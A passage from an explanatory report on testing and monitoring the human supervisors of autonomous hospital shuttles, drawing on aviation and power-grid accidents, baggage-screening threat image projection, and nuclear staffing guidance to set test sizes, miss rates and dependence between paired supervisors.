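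The hospital needs that last rule most. If an alert arrives only when something goes wrong, then for most of the year no one can tell whether it still works. The shuttles could send a signal every second, and Ruth's and Owen's screens could show a warning if it stops. The warning has to come from equipment that doesn't depend on the alarm software.

### Absent, unaware or without authority

Each accident had at least one person who might have broken the chain of events.

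| Who might have helped | Where they were | Why they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Second Zurich controller | Resting | Not at the workstation |
| Tupolev's co-pilot | In the cockpit | Noticed the contradiction, but had no assigned function |
| Washington's assistant controller | In the tower | Was taking notes |
| Washington's supervisor | In the tower | Thought traffic was light, so never used his authority |
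| MISO's staff | On duty in Indiana | Their analysis program wasn't working |
| AEP's staff | At the neighbouring utility | Saw the fault and reported it, but could not act on FirstEnergy's network |

Zurich was the only case in which a controller was absent. A minimum staffing rule would have helped there if Skyguide had enforced it. It would not have helped in Washington, where the tower met its staffing requirement, and would have helped little in Ohio, where another FirstEnergy operator would have looked at the same failed alarm list.

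The people with the best information were often outside the control room. Karlsruhe's controllers and AEP's staff both detected the danger on their own equipment, which fits the idea that separate displays make failures less dependent. Karlsruhe's controllers couldn't get through by telephone, and AEP's staff got through but weren't believed. This kind of backup needs an independent telephone line and a rule that whoever answers must check the report against something other than the screen already in front of him. It also helps if the outsider can act directly. At the hospital, a porter who sees a shuttle following cones into traffic should be able to stop it without first convincing Ruth.

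The blackout also bears on NuScale's argument that a small crew is enough when there is plenty of time. A crew of three with 90 minutes to act is in a strong position only if it has a reliable way to know when the 90 minutes have begun. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first line failure and the collapse, enough to phone an expert or decide to cut demand. They used almost none of it because they didn't know anything was wrong. NuScale's tests did include failures of automation, and its approval depends on the alarms and displays working as designed.

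## Testing a staffing arrangement before and during service

The miss rates used so far for Ruth and Owen are guesses, and so is the dependence between them. The hospital can measure both by staging problems and recording what Ruth and Owen each do.

### Setting the target and running the test

The hospital first has to decide how many missed hazards it can accept, then compare that with the number it should expect, which is the miss rate times the number of hazards. If each of its twelve shuttles meets 10 real hazards a month, the fleet meets 1,440 a year, and a pair of supervisors that misses 1% of them misses about 14. If that is too many, the hospital needs a lower miss rate or fewer hazards.

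Each type of event also needs a time limit, such as 6.75 seconds for the moved cones or two minutes for a shuttle that has stopped safely. Everyone tested should meet that limit. When a nuclear plant's safety analysis relies on an operator's action, the NRC (2016), in the human-factors chapter of its Standard Review Plan, expects the crews' average time to be no longer than the analysts estimated and every crew to finish within the time available, with a margin. If four people stop the shuttle for the moved cones after 3, 3, 4 and 8 seconds, their average of 4.5 seconds is within the limit, but the fourth person takes too long.

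The events should include hazards that the shuttle doesn't report, requests for advice, and wrong decisions by Ruth for Owen to correct. They should also include harmless scenes that look awkward, to show who stops the shuttle too readily. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists four possible outcomes of an airport screener's decision. The hospital needs to count the same four: hazards caught, hazards missed, harmless scenes passed and harmless scenes stopped.

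Ruth and Owen then each work through a set of events alone, followed by an equally difficult set together. The solo runs show what one supervisor achieves and provide a baseline for checking whether either makes less effort when they work together. In the joint runs, each needs a private button, and the scene must keep playing until the time limit so that the slower person's response counts too.

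The hospital should then repeat the joint runs in harder conditions:

| Condition | How to stage it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | Two shuttles ask for advice while passengers call | Whether anybody still watches the moving shuttles |
| Long quiet period | Nothing happens for two hours, then a hazard appears | Slow or missed responses |
| Handover | A hazard appears while Nadia is taking a shuttle from Ruth | Whether each expects the other to act |
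| Shared outage | Both screens freeze on a normal-looking picture | How long it takes either person to notice |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for similar conditions when it reviews nuclear plants. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) is the guidance its staff use to judge whether a plant's design suits the people who run it. The test scenarios include a sudden burst of signals after a quiet spell, night work, shift turnover, failed displays and a common-cause failure of the control system. Some should be designed to lead the crew into an error, to see whether they recover. The NRC also warns against choosing too many scenarios that are familiar, easy to stage or expected to end well.

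### Faults that supervisors can't tell from real ones

People watch more carefully when they know that a test is under way. A seeded fault avoids this problem because it appears during ordinary work and looks real.

Airports have an established way to test baggage screeners during service, called threat image projection. The system adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports measure a screener's performance by the share of these images they catch. Under European Union rules, a screener who falls below the minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

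The images don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of them from one European airport, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat was at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a hiding place that no terrorist would choose, such as the top of a small purse. Most of the unrealistic images had threats added to loose items in a tray. The screeners judged 65% of the tray images unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with threats in bags.

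Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the test images. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats but are still useful for comparing screeners. The overstatement could be about six percentage points. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones, so they missed about 18% of those instead of 12%.

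Seeded faults also change the performance they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra test displays would help. The participants, all students, searched for letters hidden among similar ones. In one experiment, adding test displays raised the share of other targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. A final experiment suggested that the test displays helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

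This helps an organisation that seeds faults all year round, but complicates a test before service. If the hospital stages 300 hazards in a few weeks, Ruth and Owen will come to expect them and will probably miss a smaller share than they would in a normal month.

The benefit also depended on which targets the researchers planted. When every test display contained the same target letter, participants got no better at finding another letter that was just as rare. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the tests. If the hospital stages only pedestrians in its tests, it shouldn't expect its supervisors to get better at noticing moved cones.

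Seeded faults also add work. In two of the experiments, participants took about 6% and 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target, though a third experiment showed no delay. A supervisor who spends longer on each shuttle takes longer to get back to the others.

Riz à Porta and colleagues describe avoiding odd-looking images by preparing complete pictures of bags with threats inside and checking them in advance. This works only where the screener can't see the actual bag. Remote supervisors can't see the shuttle directly, so the hospital could play them a recording of a whole scene, as long as the weather and light match. But the recording hides the real road, so somebody else has to watch the road while it plays, and Ruth's stop button must still stop the real shuttle. This would be sensible only on shuttles running without passengers.

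### Reading the results

Suppose the hospital stages 300 hazards while Ruth and Owen watch together, and gets these results:

| | Owen catches | Owen misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth catches | 252 | 18 | 270 |
| Ruth misses | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **Total** | 270 | 30 | 300 |

The two supervisors each missed 10% of the 300 events. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 3 of the same events (300 × 10% × 10%). They both missed 12, so the joint miss rate is 4% instead of 1%. Independent supervisors would both miss 12 or more events in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests.

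Owen missed 12 of the 30 events that Ruth missed, or 40%, compared with his usual 10%. The general dependence equation then gives:

d = (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33

This is also the correlation between their misses, and it lies between the nuclear industry's values for moderate and high dependence. With only 12 joint misses, the true figures could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is about 2% to 7%. If Owen's 10% is exact, the interval for d is about 0.14 to 0.55, which includes both the moderate and the high value.

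The 12 events are worth studying one by one. If nine of them involved glare on the same camera, a better camera could reduce the joint misses to about three.

Unrealistic events would distort these results. Suppose 100 of the 300 looked fake, and both supervisors caught all of them. Each supervisor missed 15% of the 200 realistic events, and 6% were missed by both, so the pair is worse than the 4% suggests. The correlation falls slightly, to 0.29, because part of the apparent dependence came from mixing very easy events with harder ones.

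### How many events are enough

A test with no joint misses is strong evidence of a low joint miss rate only if it includes enough events. If a pair's true joint miss rate is p, the chance that they get through n independent events without a joint miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 events, so the hospital needs 299 events without a joint miss to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000.

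If the hospital waited for real hazards, a single shuttle meeting 10 a month would take two and a half years to reach 299.

The test is also hard on good pairs. A pair whose true joint miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 events without a joint miss. A longer test can allow a few:

| Joint misses allowed | Events needed to claim a rate below 1% | Chance that a pair with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
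|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

The hospital has to choose the length of the test in advance, because extending it each time the pair fails gives a poor pair extra chances to pass by luck.

Even 299 events without a joint miss are evidence about only one pair of supervisors and one mix of hazards. Testing every harder condition to the same standard would take about 1,200 more events. Quiet periods would take the longest to test, because one hazard every two hours gives only four events per shift. A reasonable compromise is to run the full number in normal conditions and about 20 events in each harder condition, spread over several pairs. Twenty events are too few to confirm a low miss rate, but they would probably reveal a very high one. If the supervisors jointly miss 20% of hazards during handovers, there is about a 99% chance of seeing at least one joint miss in 20 handover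 events.

The hospital needs fewer events in the solo runs if it is looking for a large loss of effort. A one-quarter drop in effort, like the one in Cymek's experiment, would raise a person's miss rate from 10% to 32.5%. With about 50 events alone and 50 with a partner, the hospital would detect that rise four times out of five. To detect a rise from 8% to 10% as reliably, it would need about 3,200 of each.

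### What nuclear regulators ask for

Under NUREG-1791, the NRC's 2005 guidance on exemptions from its crew rules, a company can support its plan for an unusual crew with operating experience, simulator tests with real people, or computer models of how people perform. Models make it easy to compare crews, but the NRC notes that they often rest on limited data and are open to challenge. The same is true of the queueing formulas for the two hospitals' shared team.

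The company has to state what counts as a pass. The NRC's examples include starting a task within 60 seconds of an event, taking no more than 10% longer than the nominal time, and omitting no actions. Ten runs without an omission show only, with 95% confidence, that the omission rate is below about 26%.

Reviewers also check that the plan gives nobody too much or too little to do, and that no job combines conflicting duties. The NRC's example is a senior operator who has to keep an overview of the plant while working the controls or answering questions from outside the control room.

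In its 2016 review plan, the NRC requires the minimum crew to cope with the most demanding tasks, including several at once, until more staff arrive, which usually means for the first hour of an emergency. The NRC calls performance under high workload "fragile" because a crew can finish everything on time and still have no spare capacity for another complication. NRC staff decided to audit the high-workload scenarios that NuScale had written for its staffing tests. Once a crew has passed a scenario, the hospital could go further and run it again with one extra problem, such as a failed telephone.

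Canada's nuclear regulator also has a guide to minimum staffing, G-323. Shoukas, Vieira and Phyland describe the Canadian nuclear industry's first use of it, at the Pickering plant in 2009–2010, where the minimum crew had to be ready for every possible emergency. In *Validation of the Minimum Staff Complement for the NRU Reactor*, Dadashi, Dadashi and Hughes write that abnormal conditions are especially hard to staff for because people's tasks and priorities change and some equipment may be unavailable.

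Reviewers of advanced reactors licensed under Part 53 now use the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), which covers several matters that a simulator test can easily miss. Under the guidance, a company should list who may stand in for whom, describe any temporary shortfall it would allow, and state how long people need to arrive or log in. If the crew relies on an engineer outside the control room for advice, it needs two ways to reach that person, different enough that one event is unlikely to disable both. NRC staff have previously accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes for this engineer. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, and it has no legal bearing on shuttles, but the same points are easy to test. For example, the hospital can call Tom without warning and time how long he takes to reach a desk.

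### Signs of decay in service

A staffing arrangement can get worse after it passes its test. The NRC's 2016 plan says that changes in a plant's design, procedures and training can affect how reliably operators act. The NRC expects the company to keep monitoring the operator actions its safety analysis relies on and to have a formal way to correct problems, but doesn't expect it to repeat the whole validation. The hospital could likewise repeat the relevant part of its test after a software update or a change of route, and deliberately introduce a few faults every week.

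Interpreting seeded-fault results takes patience. Suppose Owen usually misses 10% of seeded faults and meets 90 of them in three months. He would miss 15 or more by chance about 3% of the time, compared with about 80% of the time if his miss rate had doubled to 20%. One bad week is almost no evidence that his miss rate has changed, and joint misses are even rarer than individual ones, so the hospital also needs signs that it can read from its daily logs.

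A backup who never disagrees is one such sign. In the 300-event test, Ruth and Owen gave different answers 12% of the time. If they then agree on 50 similar requests in a row, Owen may be copying her, because at that rate such a run would happen by chance only about once in 600 times. The hospital can fix this by hiding her answer until he has given his own. To check whether this works, it can include requests with known answers and count how many he gets right. It shouldn't rely on a rise in disagreements, because he could produce one by objecting at random.

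Supervisors may also take longer to acknowledge prompts. The hospital should track the share of late acknowledgements as well as the average time, since an average of two seconds can include a few that take ten. If the delays cluster at busy times, Ruth needs fewer duties. If they come late in a quiet shift, she needs a break or a change of task. Afterwards, late acknowledgements should become rarer at the same hour and workload, without a rise in missed faults, which could mean she has learned to press the button before she looks.

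The pooled team of eight should leave 3.0% of requests unserved at a load of 4. If that share doubles to about 6%, either the load has risen by a fifth or one of the eight is regularly away from the desk. The hospital can tell which from request times and login records. A ninth person would bring the share back to about 3% if the load has risen, but if an operator is regularly away, the team needs that person back at the desk. The remedy has worked if the share stays near 3% through several busy periods without a drop in how often the shuttles request help.

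Informal swaps are harder to see because they leave no record. Ruth may ask Farid to watch her shuttles while she makes a call, although he has never practised stopping one. The display still names her as the holder. A short list of who may replace whom, with a way to record a swap in a few seconds, is a better remedy than a ban, which would probably just hide the swaps. The number of recorded swaps should rise at first, which is a good sign. To check the records, Nadia can ask at random moments who has shuttle 3 and compare the answer with the display.
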